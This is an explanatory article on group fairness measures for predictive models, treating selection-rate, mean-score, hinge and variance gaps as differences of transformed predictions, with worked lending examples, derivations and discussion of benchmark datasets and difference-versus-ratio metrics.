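# Group fairness measured as a difference of expected transformed predictions: selection rates, mean scores, hinge surrogates and score variance

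## What is compared when two groups receive scores from the same model?

Group fairness is a family of statistical criteria for judging whether a predictive model treats groups of people, such as men and women, alike. Banks, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial, and a model that learns from past data can carry the inequalities in that data into new decisions. A group criterion compares a statistic of the model's output across groups, such as the share of people the model approves, their average score, or the spread of their scores. Groups can be equal on one of these statistics and far apart on another, so whether a model is judged fair can depend on which one an engineer or auditor picks.

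### Scores and decisions

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Its model takes what the bank knows about an applicant, x, and returns a score f(x), here a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment. The bank approves everyone whose score is above a threshold, say 0.5. (For models whose scores can be any real number, the usual threshold is 0.) According to *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the rule with the fewest errors approves exactly those applicants whose true probability of repaying is above one half. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan should use a higher threshold.

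The sensitive attribute S defines the two groups, S=0 and S=1. Removing S from the data seldom removes its influence, because many features differ slightly between the groups and together reveal a person's group quite accurately. This is one reason to examine the model's outputs as well as its inputs.

Suppose four people apply from each group. The scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in group 0, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 in group 1. The conditional expectation E(f(x) | S=0) is the average score in group 0, which is 0.5. The average in group 1 is 0.4. The variance is the average squared distance from the group's own mean, which is 0.05 in group 0 and 0.065 in group 1. The cumulative distribution F₀(t) is the share of group 0 with a score of t or less, so the share of group 0 that the bank approves at threshold t is 1 − F₀(t). F₁(t) is defined the same way for group 1.

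| Threshold | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0% |

### Parity of one decision and parity of the whole score

Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of group membership S. For a yes-or-no decision D, this means both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, P(D=1 | S=0) = P(D=1 | S=1). The bank above meets the requirement at a threshold of 0.5. If it raises the threshold to 0.75, it approves a quarter of group 0 and nobody in group 1, although the model and the applicants are unchanged.

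Independence of the decision concerns one threshold, while independence of the whole score is a stronger requirement that F₀(t) = F₁(t) at every t. If the whole score is independent of S, then so is every decision made by cutting it at a common threshold, as *Classification* points out, though decisions made with different thresholds for each group may not be. Independence at a single threshold does not guarantee that the whole score is independent of S, but independence at every threshold does, because the cumulative distribution function determines the whole distribution of scores.

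Real scores can fall far short of the stronger requirement. The same chapter plots credit scores for 174,047 people, which the US Federal Reserve published using data from 2003. The cumulative distributions for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers clearly differ. A lender using these scores could still equalise its approval rates by choosing a separate threshold for each group.

*Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017) describes a related mismatch in methods for training fair models. Several of those methods imposed independence on the model's estimated probabilities, which treats the bank as approving each applicant at random with probability equal to the score, whereas banks apply a fixed cut-off. In the toy example, random approval would accept 50% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 on average, while the cut-off at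 0.5 accepts half of each. Changing two existing methods to impose independence on the actual decisions, while also allowing for errors in how the model describes the data, improved fairness drastically.

### Where the criterion came from

Demographic parity has a forerunner in research on educational testing. In 1971, Richard Darlington included independence among four criteria for test fairness and argued that the criteria conflict except in degenerate cases. Computer scientists arrived at the idea again decades later. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy posed the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute. They worried that the training data might combine sources with different labelling standards or come from a biased decision process.

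Calders and Sicco Verwer followed in 2010 with a version for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. The paper's abstract, reprinted in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), gives the same motive. Their measure, the Calders–Verwer score, is the rate of favourable decisions in the unprotected group minus the rate in the protected group. As Kamishima and colleagues note, a score of zero means full independence when both the decision and the attribute have two values, because a single probability determines the distribution of a yes-or-no variable. The training procedure moves the score towards zero in small steps. If the model makes fewer positive predictions than the training data contain, the procedure raises the protected group's chances of a positive result; otherwise it lowers the other group's. This keeps the total number of positive predictions roughly equal to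 the number of positives in the training data.

The absolute value of the Calders–Verwer score is the selection-rate gap, ΔDP. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a model that predicts a high salary for 70% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 0.3. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) still defines demographic parity as keeping the absolute difference between two positive rates below some tolerance.

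### The objection from differing outcomes

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argued in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that demographic parity is seriously flawed for two reasons. A firm can satisfy it by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. And when the true outcome is more common in one group, a perfect predictor violates it.

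In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) imagine two groups of mortgage applicants: 6,000 people with long working lives, of whom 2,000 repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 do. These shares, 33% and 10%, are the groups' base rates. A bank that foresaw every outcome and approved exactly the people who would repay on time would have a selection-rate gap of 23 percentage points. It could close the gap by raising the young workers' approval rate to a third, but it would then make about 467 loans to people who will not repay on time. It could instead cut the older group's rate to a tenth, which would mean turning away 1,400 people who would have repaid on time.

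Whatever the model, the share of wrong decisions within a group is at least the difference between the group's approval rate and its base rate. If two groups have the same approval rate, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Bargh and colleagues cite a similar result by Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon, that equal approval rates lead to a large error for at least one group whenever base rates differ.

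The first criticism, about careless selection, goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, 2011). The paper describes a self-fulfilling prophecy in which an organisation selects unqualified members of a group, and their later failures then serve as grounds for discriminating against that group. It also notes that parity for a whole group does not imply parity for the subsets within it. The harm from careless selection can occur without malice. A company with less data on one group will choose less well within it, and equal hiring rates will hide the difference until performance reviews reveal it.

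Using Federal Reserve scores and assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, *Classification* picks the most profitable thresholds that equalise approval rates across the four groups. Among people who went on to fall seriously behind on their debts, the share whom the lender would have approved (the false positive rate) is then more than three times as high for Black borrowers as for Asian borrowers. Approval is of doubtful benefit to people who cannot keep up with the loan. The exercise only moves thresholds on a finished score, so it may overstate what parity would cost a lender who could retrain the model.

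### The reply about recorded outcomes

All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy suspected that they might not be, and Kamishima and colleagues explicitly state that the independence requirement assumes the training labels may be unfair or unreliable because of past decisions against the protected group. If so, a predictor that matches the labels perfectly may only reproduce past discrimination.

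The strength of the reply depends on the label. Bargh and colleagues contrast mortgage repayment, which the bank can check, with historical hiring decisions, which are the judgements of earlier managers. The reply is strong for hiring and weaker for repayment, although the bank has repayment records only for the people it chose to lend to. Parity also does not correct a bad label, since a model that satisfies it may still rank people within each group by the same suspect record.

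Some defences of parity don't depend on any claim about labels. One is that all groups are equally entitled to the good being allocated, whatever their base rates. Others are practical. Parity needs no outcome data, which are often missing, and *Classification* notes that independence is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically, which probably explains some of its popularity. The case for parity also depends on what a positive prediction means. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), set parity aside for tools that predict reoffending because it was hard to motivate in that setting.

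### Criteria that use the outcome

The main alternatives compare people across groups who have the same outcome, Y. Equal opportunity requires P(D=1 | Y=1, S=0) = P(D=1 | Y=1, S=1). In lending, this means that people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Equalized odds adds the same condition for Y=0, so that people who would default also have equal chances of approval. Equal opportunity therefore equalises the true positive rate (TPR), and equalized odds equalises the false positive rate (FPR) as well. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria, which is much of their appeal for Hardt and colleagues, but both depend on Y being trustworthy.

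Can a bank have demographic parity and equalized odds together? Bargh and colleagues answer with a short derivation. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates, and suppose equalized odds holds, so that both groups share one TPR and one FPR. Group 0's approval rate is then p₀·TPR + (1 − p₀)·FPR, and group 1's has the same form with p₁. Subtracting one from the other gives

q₀ − q₁ = (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR),

where q₀ and q₁ are the approval rates. The difference vanishes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case people who will repay and people who will not have the same chance of approval, and the bank might as well draw lots. Their mortgage example has four versions, each with base rates of 0.33 for the experienced workers and 0.10 for the young ones.

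| Version | FPR, experienced / young | TPR, experienced / young | Approved, experienced / young |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.43 / 0.34 |
| C | 0.10 / 0.26 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| D | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.35 |

Version A satisfies every criterion but selects people at random. B has equalized odds without parity. C and D have parity, but C treats people who would default differently depending on their group, and D does the same to people who would repay. The formula also shows that, under equalized odds, the selection-rate gap widens as the model gets better at telling the two outcomes apart, reaching the full 23 points when the model is perfect.

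The incompatibility was known before 2026. *Classification* proves it for whole scores when the outcome has only two values; with three or more, the two criteria can hold together. Bargh and colleagues mostly add a practical warning. An audit that checks only approval rates cannot detect unequal error rates, and a gap in approval rates does not prove that error rates are unequal. An auditor should therefore determine or estimate whether base rates differ before drawing strong conclusions from either result.

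### The usual test data

Experiments on these measures mostly reuse a few public datasets. *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes three of them. Adult holds records of over 40,000 people from the 1994 US Census, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the sensitive attribute. COMPAS, named after a commercial tool for assessing the risk of reoffending, covers over 5,000 people from Florida. The model predicts whether they reoffend within two years, and the groups are racial. Health contains hospital records and insurance claims for over 60,000 patients. The target is an index of ten-year death risk, and the sensitive attribute is age, split at 70. Bank Marketing comes from a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns, and the task is to predict which clients will take out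 a term deposit, often with age as the sensitive attribute. ACSIncome is a newer income-prediction task built from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is a different survey from the one behind Adult, although Kim and colleagues call ACSIncome a pre-processed version of Adult.

Frances Ding and colleagues created ACSIncome in 2021 because they distrusted the Adult dataset. Adult's data are old, and its $50,000 income threshold is arbitrary and high for the period, especially for women. A different threshold can change both the measured gap and the apparent benefit of a fairness method. In the same year, Michelle Bao and colleagues criticised the use of COMPAS as a benchmark. Its labels record contact with the justice system, which depends on policing as well as behaviour, and the data contain measurement errors. A smaller gap on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence about what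 would happen in a court.

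## How can one formula give several fairness criteria?

An approval rate is an average. If a bank gives each approved applicant a 1 and everyone else a 0, the average within a group is that group's approval rate. Demographic parity therefore compares two averages. Several other criteria do the same and differ only in the number that each person contributes. Kim and colleagues put this into a definition. Take a function φ, apply it to every score, average the results within each group, and take the absolute difference:

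DP_φ(f) = |E[φ(f(x)) | S=0] − E[φ(f(x)) | S=1]|.

This number is the φ-fairness level. Kim and colleagues allow any real number as a score and set the threshold at 0. They name three choices of φ (the indicator, the identity and the hinge). Their theorems concern powers of the score, such as w², because combinations of low powers can approximate any reasonably smooth function. The table applies four choices of φ to four scores.

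| φ | Formula | Score −2 | Score −0.5 | Score 0.5 | Score 2 | Resulting measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 if w > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Selection-rate gap |
| Identity | w | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Mean gap |
| Hinge | max(w + 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Hinge gap |
| Square | w² | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | Gap in average squared score |

Under the indicator, scores of 0.5 and 2 count the same, since both lead to approval. Under the identity, the higher score counts four times as much. The hinge is flat up to −1 and then rises by the same amount as the score. The square gives the same value to a clear rejection at −2 and a clear approval at 2, so the gap depends on how far scores lie from zero, not on their sign.

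### A weight for every threshold

These measures look less alike than they are. A short derivation turns each of them into a combination of approval-rate gaps.

Write G_s(t) for 1 − F_s(t), the approval rate of group s at threshold t. Suppose all scores lie between a and b, and take one person with score w. The value φ(w) is the value at the bottom of the scale plus everything φ gains on the way up to w:

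φ(w) = φ(a) + ∫ φ′(t) dt, with t running from a to w.

The thresholds between a and w are exactly the ones this person would clear. The integral can therefore run over the whole scale if φ′(t) counts only where w > t. Averaging over group s replaces "this person clears t" with the share of the group that clears t:

E[φ(f(x)) | S=s] = φ(a) + ∫ φ′(t) G_s(t) dt.

Subtracting one group from the other removes φ(a), which leaves

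DP_φ(f) = |∫ φ′(t) (G₀(t) − G₁(t)) dt|.

The bracket is the signed difference in approval rates at threshold t, positive when group 0 has the higher rate. Every φ-fairness level is a weighted total of these differences, with weights given by the slope of φ.

- The indicator is flat except for a jump of 1 at zero, so all the weight sits on the single threshold 0.
- The identity has a slope of 1 everywhere, so every threshold has the same weight.
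- The hinge has a slope of 1 above −1 and 0 below. Thresholds above −1 count equally and the rest do not count.
- The square has a slope of 2t. Thresholds far from zero weigh most, and those below zero have negative weights.

We can check this with the bank from the introduction, where the scores were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in group 0, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 in group 1. Group 0's approval rate is 25 percentage points higher at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 0.8, and the rates are equal elsewhere. Multiplying the gap of 0.25 by the total length of those two ranges, 0.4, gives 0.1, which is the difference between the groups' average scores of 0.5 and 0.4.

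Other functions in use fit the same scheme. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, apply φ to the distance between the score and the threshold. They list several functions, including max(t, 0), which weights all thresholds above the bank's own equally, and the S-shaped sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), whose weights form a bell centred on the bank's threshold. They recommend scaling such functions, for instance to σ(10t), which makes the bell narrower and taller and brings the measure closer to the selection-rate gap.

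They also restate that the covariance between the score and S, which many training methods use as a fairness measure, equals the signed mean gap multiplied by N₀N₁/N², where N₀ and N₁ are the group sizes and N is their total. This factor is 0.25 when the groups are the same size and 0.09 when one group makes up a tenth of the data. Capping the covariance at 0.01 therefore allows a mean gap of up to 0.04 in the first case and about 0.11 in the second.

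### When gaps cancel

The absolute value in the identity is outside the integral, so approval-rate gaps offset each other if group 0 has the higher rate at some thresholds and group 1 at others.

In example A, group 0 has scores −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and group 1 has scores −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The groups' approval rates differ over three intervals of the score scale, each of length 1.

| Thresholds | Group 0 above | Group 1 above | Signed gap |
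|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to −0.5 | 75% | 100% | −0.25 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 75% | 25% | +0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0% | 25% | −0.25 |

At the threshold of 0, the bank approves three people from group 0 and one from group 1, a selection-rate gap of 0.5. With all thresholds weighted equally, the mean gap is −0.25 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0. The hinge leaves out thresholds below −1, which halves the first term, so the hinge gap is −0.125 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.125. The variance gap is also 0, because group 1's scores are group 0's with the signs reversed, and squaring removes the signs. The cube φ(w) = w³ preserves them and gives a level of 1.5.

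With a sigmoid, the level depends strongly on the width of the weights. For the same eight people, it is about 0.025 with σ(t) and 0.49 with σ(10t).

Example B has two people in each group, with scores of −1 and 1 in group 0 and −3 and 3 in group 1. The bank approves half of each group. Group 0 has the higher approval rate for thresholds between −3 and −1, and group 1 has the higher rate between 1 and 3. With equal weights, these two differences cancel. The hinge gives no weight to the lower range, so only group 1's advantage counts and the hinge gap is 1. The square gives negative weight to thresholds below zero, which reverses the sign of group 0's advantage, so the two differences add up instead of cancelling.

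| Measure | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean gap | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge gap | 0.125 | 1 |
| Gap in average squared score | 0 | 8 |
| Variance gap | 0 | 8 |

Which of the two models ranks as fairer depends on the column of weights. Model B has the smaller selection-rate gap, but the hinge and variance gaps are smaller for model A, under which the bank approves 75% of one group and 25% of the other.

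Economists use the same identity to compare lotteries, with a utility function in place of φ, and cancellation is central to their results. Xie, Sun and Zou (2026), in *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion*, study when every investor of a given type prefers one lottery to another. If the two cumulative distributions cross once, the answer depends on whether the weighted area between them before the crossing is at least as large as the weighted area after it.

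An example adapted from the paper has two groups of applicants. Scores in group 0 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In group 1, a share p score 0 and everyone else scores 1. When p is 1/2, the gap in mean scores is 0 and the gap in mean squared scores is 1/6. When p is 2/3, the gap in mean scores is 1/6 and the gap in mean squared scores is 0. In this example, an engineer who tuned the model until one gap reached zero would move the other away from zero.

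### Why the variance gap is not in the family

Kim and colleagues list the variance gap next to the selection-rate gap and the mean gap in their table of measures. Setting φ(w) = w² gives the gap in average squares, which equals the variance gap in both examples above only because every group in them has a mean of zero.

No fixed φ can give the gap in score variance. If one did, it would have to give the right gap when everyone in one group scores a and everyone in the other scores b. Both groups have zero variance, so the gap is 0 and φ(a) must equal φ(b). Since a and b can be any two scores, φ must be constant. But a constant φ gives a gap of 0 for every pair of groups, and the variance gap between a group with scores of −1 and 1 and a group with two scores of 0 is 1.

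Variance cannot be written as the average of a fixed φ, because it is not linear in the distribution. If a bank pools two equally large groups, the average of φ over the pool is midway between the groups' averages. But if everyone in one group scores 0 and everyone in the other scores 1, each group has a variance of zero while the pool has a variance of 0.25. Computing a variance requires the group's own mean, and a φ chosen in advance cannot depend on that mean.

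In the bank's data, the two measures rank the groups in opposite orders. Group 0 has the higher average squared score, 0.3 against 0.225, while group 1 has the higher variance, 0.065 against 0.05.

### The same model on a different scale

Many models can output their scores in more than one form. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, computes the log-odds of repayment, log(p/(1 − p)), then converts them into a probability p. A probability threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a log-odds threshold of 0, so both forms lead to the same approvals.

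Probabilities and log-odds can give different mean gaps. Suppose group 0 has two applicants with repayment probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, and both applicants in group 1 have 0.6. The average probabilities are 0.55 and 0.6, so the mean gap is 0.05. The log-odds are about −1.386 and 2.197 in group 0 and 0.405 for both applicants in group 1. Both groups average about 0.405, and the mean gap is exactly 0. The bank approves half of group 0 and all of group 1 on either scale.

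The difference comes from the threshold weights. Averaging log-odds is the same as averaging probabilities transformed by φ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), and the weight at each threshold is the slope of φ, 1/(p(1 − p)). The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9, and about 101 at 0.99. Reporting mean log-odds therefore gives much more weight to differences among people whose predicted probabilities are near 0 or 1.

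The mean gap and the hinge gap depend on the scale of the scores. If an engineer multiplies every score by ten, no decision changes at a threshold of 0, but the mean gap becomes ten times as large. The hinge gap does not change in proportion to the scores, because the corner of the hinge stays at −1. In example A, halving every score reduces the hinge gap from 0.125 to 0, and doubling every score raises it to 0.5. A tolerance such as "no more than 0.05" therefore has no meaning for these measures until someone fixes the scale. The selection-rate gap stays the same when the scores are rescaled, provided that the threshold is rescaled with them.

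Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, raise the problem for credit scoring. A company could lower the measured disparity without changing anyone's rank by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups are close and shrinking the parts where they are far apart. They propose weighting each threshold by how many people in the population score there, which amounts to replacing scores with ranks. Increasing transformations don't change ranks, so the result is the same for probabilities and log-odds. However, φ then depends on the population, so a new set of applicants changes the measure even if the model stays the same.

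### Comparing people with the same outcome

The formula extends to equal opportunity and equalized odds with one more condition. For equal opportunity, the average runs only over people who would repay:

|E[φ(f(x)) | S=0, Y=1] − E[φ(f(x)) | S=1, Y=1]|.

With the indicator as φ, this is the difference in true positive rates. For equalized odds, Kim and colleagues compute the same quantity for Y=0 and add the two. The threshold identity carries over once G_s(t) refers to the people in group s who have the outcome in question. (Kim and colleagues write equal opportunity with Y=0, whereas Hardt and colleagues use Y=1 for the favourable outcome, so anyone comparing figures needs to check how the data code the outcome.)

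Suppose the people who repay the bank are those with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in group 0, and those with scores of 0.6 and 0.7 in group 1.

| People compared | Average score, group 0 / group 1 | Approved at 0.5, group 0 / group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 / 0.4 | 50% / 50% |
| Those who repay | 0.6 / 0.65 | 67% / 100% |
| Those who do not | 0.2 / 0.15 | 0% / 0% |

Group 1 has the lower average overall but the higher average among people who repay, because fewer of its members repay. The level for equal opportunity is 0.05 when φ is the identity and 0.33 when φ is the indicator. The choices of φ and the condition affect the result independently.

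Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, based their method on the versions that use average scores. They treat the average score among people who repay as a generalized true positive rate, and the average among those who do not as a generalized false positive rate. Their method adjusts a model's probabilities as little as possible, subject to limits on differences between such averages. Because they used only averages of the score itself, they could derive an explicit formula for the best adjusted score, which they could not have done for an arbitrary function of the score. They also reported results for thresholded decisions, although their method does not optimise for those.

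### More than two groups

With three or more groups, each group still has an average of φ(f(x)), but there is no single difference between the averages, so researchers summarise them in several ways. Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a bank's applicants, and the bank approves 50%, 40% and 10% of these groups, respectively. The overall approval rate is 43%.

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
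| Largest difference between two groups | 0.4 |
| Sum of the differences over all pairs | 0.8 |
| Largest distance from the overall rate | 0.33 |
| Average distance from the overall rate, weighted by group size | 0.084 |
| Variance of the group rates, weighted by group size | 0.014 |

A common choice is the largest difference between any two groups. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) defines demographic parity for yes-or-no outcomes this way. This difference depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest values, so moving another group's value between them doesn't change it. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) proposes replacing the largest difference with a measure of how unevenly a quantity is spread over all the groups.

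*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) sums the averaged threshold gap over pairs of groups. Wei and colleagues instead compare each group's average score with the overall average and require every distance to stay below a tolerance. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) does the same for decisions and calls the measure "mean difference". The name is easy to confuse with the mean gap, but this measure compares rates rather than scores.

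The average distance suits attributes such as age that have no natural groups. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that the usual two-group formula does not apply to such attributes. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) uses the average distance under the name generalized demographic parity. For age, it is the distance between the average prediction at each age and the overall average prediction, averaged over the population.

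The variance in the last row measures how much rates differ between groups, whereas the variance gap compares groups by the spread of individual scores within them. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) uses the variance of group rates to decide where to divide skin tone, a continuous attribute, into groups. It looks for the division that makes this variance largest, so that the groups show the greatest disparities.

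A tolerance that is strict under one summary may be lax under another, even with two groups. If their approval rates differ by d and one group makes up a share q of the applicants, the average distance from the overall rate is 2q(1 − q)d, which is d/2 for equal groups but 0.18d when q is a tenth. Size-weighted summaries can therefore stay small while a small group fares very badly. In the example, the average distance is 0.084, even though the bank approves only a tenth of the smallest group.

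### Weighting people instead of transforming scores

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) gives another general formula for group fairness, but uses φ differently. The model's output is already a yes-or-no decision, D, and φ assigns each person a weight, v, based on their group and outcome. The measure is the average of D·v over everyone.

For demographic parity, each person in group 0 has the weight 1/P(S=0) and each person in group 1 has the weight −1/P(S=1). In the bank's data the groups are equally large, so the weights are 2 and −2. At a threshold of 0.75, the bank approves one of the eight people, who is in group 0. The average of D·v is therefore 2/8, or 0.25, which equals the difference between the groups' approval rates of 25% and 0%. For equal opportunity, people who would not repay have a weight of zero. Criteria with several conditions need several sets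 of weights, each of which gives a gap. Ehyaei and colleagues take the largest gap, while Kim and colleagues add the gaps. For equalized odds, the sum is between one and two times the largest gap.

This formula covers conditional criteria and many groups without modification, but it cannot express the mean gap or the hinge gap because it uses scores only through the decision. Kim and colleagues' definition expresses both gaps but must be extended to cover conditional criteria and many groups. The two can be combined into |E[φ(f(x))·v]|, where φ determines the weight of each threshold and v determines which people the measure compares.

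Ehyaei and colleagues chose their form to find the largest gap that could arise if the population differed somewhat from the data. They consider all populations within a set Wasserstein distance of the data. This distance measures how far one must move people's features to turn one distribution into another. They assume that recorded groups and outcomes are correct and stay fixed, so the weights v are the same for every population they consider and only the decisions can change.

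Some criteria, such as accuracy parity, fit neither formula as it stands. Accuracy parity requires the share of correct decisions to be equal across groups, and whether a decision is correct depends on both the score and the outcome. *FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) covers it with a measure based on error rates. The measure for each group is a constant plus a weighted sum of the error rates in all the groups, and its sign shows whether the group is at an advantage. This measure also covers demographic parity, because a group's approval rate follows from its base rate and its two error rates. The φ formula can also express accuracy parity if φ may depend on the outcome y, with φ(w, y) equal to 1 when the decision at score w matches y and 0 otherwise.

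## What does a gap in selection rates measure?

An auditor needs less information to estimate the selection-rate gap than to estimate the other measures in the φ family. The auditor divides the number of positive decisions in each group by the group's size, then subtracts one rate from the other. If a bank approves 60 of 100 applicants in group 0 and 45 of 100 in group 1, the auditor can estimate the gap as 0.15 without the scores or a record of who repaid.

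In exchange, the measure ignores everything about a score except which side of the threshold it is on. (The jump from 0 to 1 also makes the gap hard to reduce directly in training, so engineers usually put a smoother function in its place.)

### One threshold at a time

Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0.5 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. The approval rate at threshold t is 1 − Φ(t − mean), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

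| Threshold | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 | Gap | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.4% | 97.7% | 0.017 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 93.3% | 84.1% | 0.092 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0.197 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 0.150 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.044 | 0.34 |

The gap is largest at a threshold of 0.25, midway between the two means, where the bell curves cross. It shrinks towards zero as the threshold moves away in either direction, because the bank then approves almost everyone or almost no one. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 2 would cut the gap by more than three quarters without changing anyone's score, but group 1's chance of approval would fall from two thirds of group 0's to one third.

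A reported gap in selection rates means little unless the threshold is reported too, and a gap measured at one threshold is a poor guide to decisions made at another. Some measures cover all thresholds at once, but they don't describe any particular set of decisions.

### Difference or ratio?

With 10,000 applicants in each group, the bank approves about 1,970 fewer people from group 1 at a threshold of 0.25, and about 440 fewer at a threshold of 2. The difference in selection rates reflects how many people the disparity affects, while the ratio compares the chances of an applicant from one group with those of an applicant from the other. By the ratio, the higher threshold is much worse for group 1.

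A short formula connects them. If M is the higher of the two rates, then

1 − ratio = gap / M.

Since M is at most 1, the shortfall in the ratio is never smaller than the gap. A bank that keeps the shortfall below 0.1 also keeps the gap below 0.1, but the reverse does not hold. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool for predicting crime with false positive rates of 0.02 for Black people and 0.01 for White people. The difference is only 0.01, yet the tool wrongly labels Black people as high-risk twice as often as White people.

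Researchers often treat a gap below 0.1 or a ratio of at least 0.8 as acceptable. A ratio of 0.8 allows a gap of up to 0.2M, where M is the higher rate, so the two limits coincide only when M is 0.5. The ratio limit is stricter when M is lower than that, and the gap limit is stricter when M is higher. For example, rates of 10% and 5% meet only the gap limit, while rates of 90% and 75% meet only the ratio limit.

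Yeh and colleagues also measured how much the difference and the ratio disagree on data. They drew 1.5 million random sets of logistic regression parameters and computed both measures on COMPAS and on LIAR, a dataset of political statements labelled by truthfulness. They compared groups on accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates. Accuracy stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, and in that range the difference almost determined the ratio. The error rates ranged from 0 to 1, and the same difference could occur with very different ratios.

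The contrast comes from the range in which the selection rates lie. If both rates are between 0.4 and 0.7, a difference of 0.1 implies a ratio between 0.80 and 0.86. If they are between 0.01 and 0.41, the same difference implies a ratio between 0.09 and 0.76.

Removing the sensitive attribute and its proxies from the inputs made large differences in error rates rarer, but the ratios still ranged from 0 to 1. Yeh and colleagues concluded that an ordinary model may already meet a limit on the difference, and they recommend the ratio unless there is a reason to prefer the difference in a particular application. Habit seems to explain much of current practice. When they asked five teams why they had trained with the difference, all five answered that earlier papers had used it.

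The recommendation is less convincing for selection rates, which their experiments did not cover. The event to count is clear for false positive rates, but for selection rates a lender can count either approvals or rejections, and the ratio depends on the choice. At a threshold of −2 in the table above, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, which looks close to parity. The rejection rates are 2.3% and 0.6%, so the bank rejects people in group 1 more than three times as often. The difference between the groups is 0.017 whether the bank counts approvals or rejections.

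Two lending datasets show how this can confuse an evaluation. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) adjusted the thresholds of models that predict loan defaults, where a positive prediction counts against the borrower. On data from the consumer lender Lending Club, one model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile 2.78 times as often as those in the highest before the adjustment, and 0.97 times as often after it. The largest difference in flagging rates between quartiles, however, only fell from 0.024 to 0.018. The adjustment brought the model close to parity by raising the flagging rate in every quartile from under 4% to about 40%, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted.

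On farm loans, the ratio between two types of business moved from 0.65 to 1.04, while the largest difference between business types more than tripled, from 0.009 to 0.031. Flagged loans surged partly because the adjusted thresholds, unlike the original ones, were chosen for balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on defaulters and on everyone else). Anyone who saw only the ratios would have concluded that the adjustment succeeded both times. Reporting both groups' rates avoids this problem because readers can compute either the ratio or the difference from them.

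### How far off can an estimate be?

The rates in the normal example are exact, but an auditor sees only a sample. Each decision is a 0 or a 1, and if a share p of the group receives a 1, the variance of a single decision is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. Averaging over n people divides the variance by n. When the samples from the two groups are independent, their variances add, so the estimated signed gap satisfies

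Var ≤ ¼(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) state this bound in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* and conclude that balanced data make the estimate more stable. The square root of the bound is the largest possible standard error.
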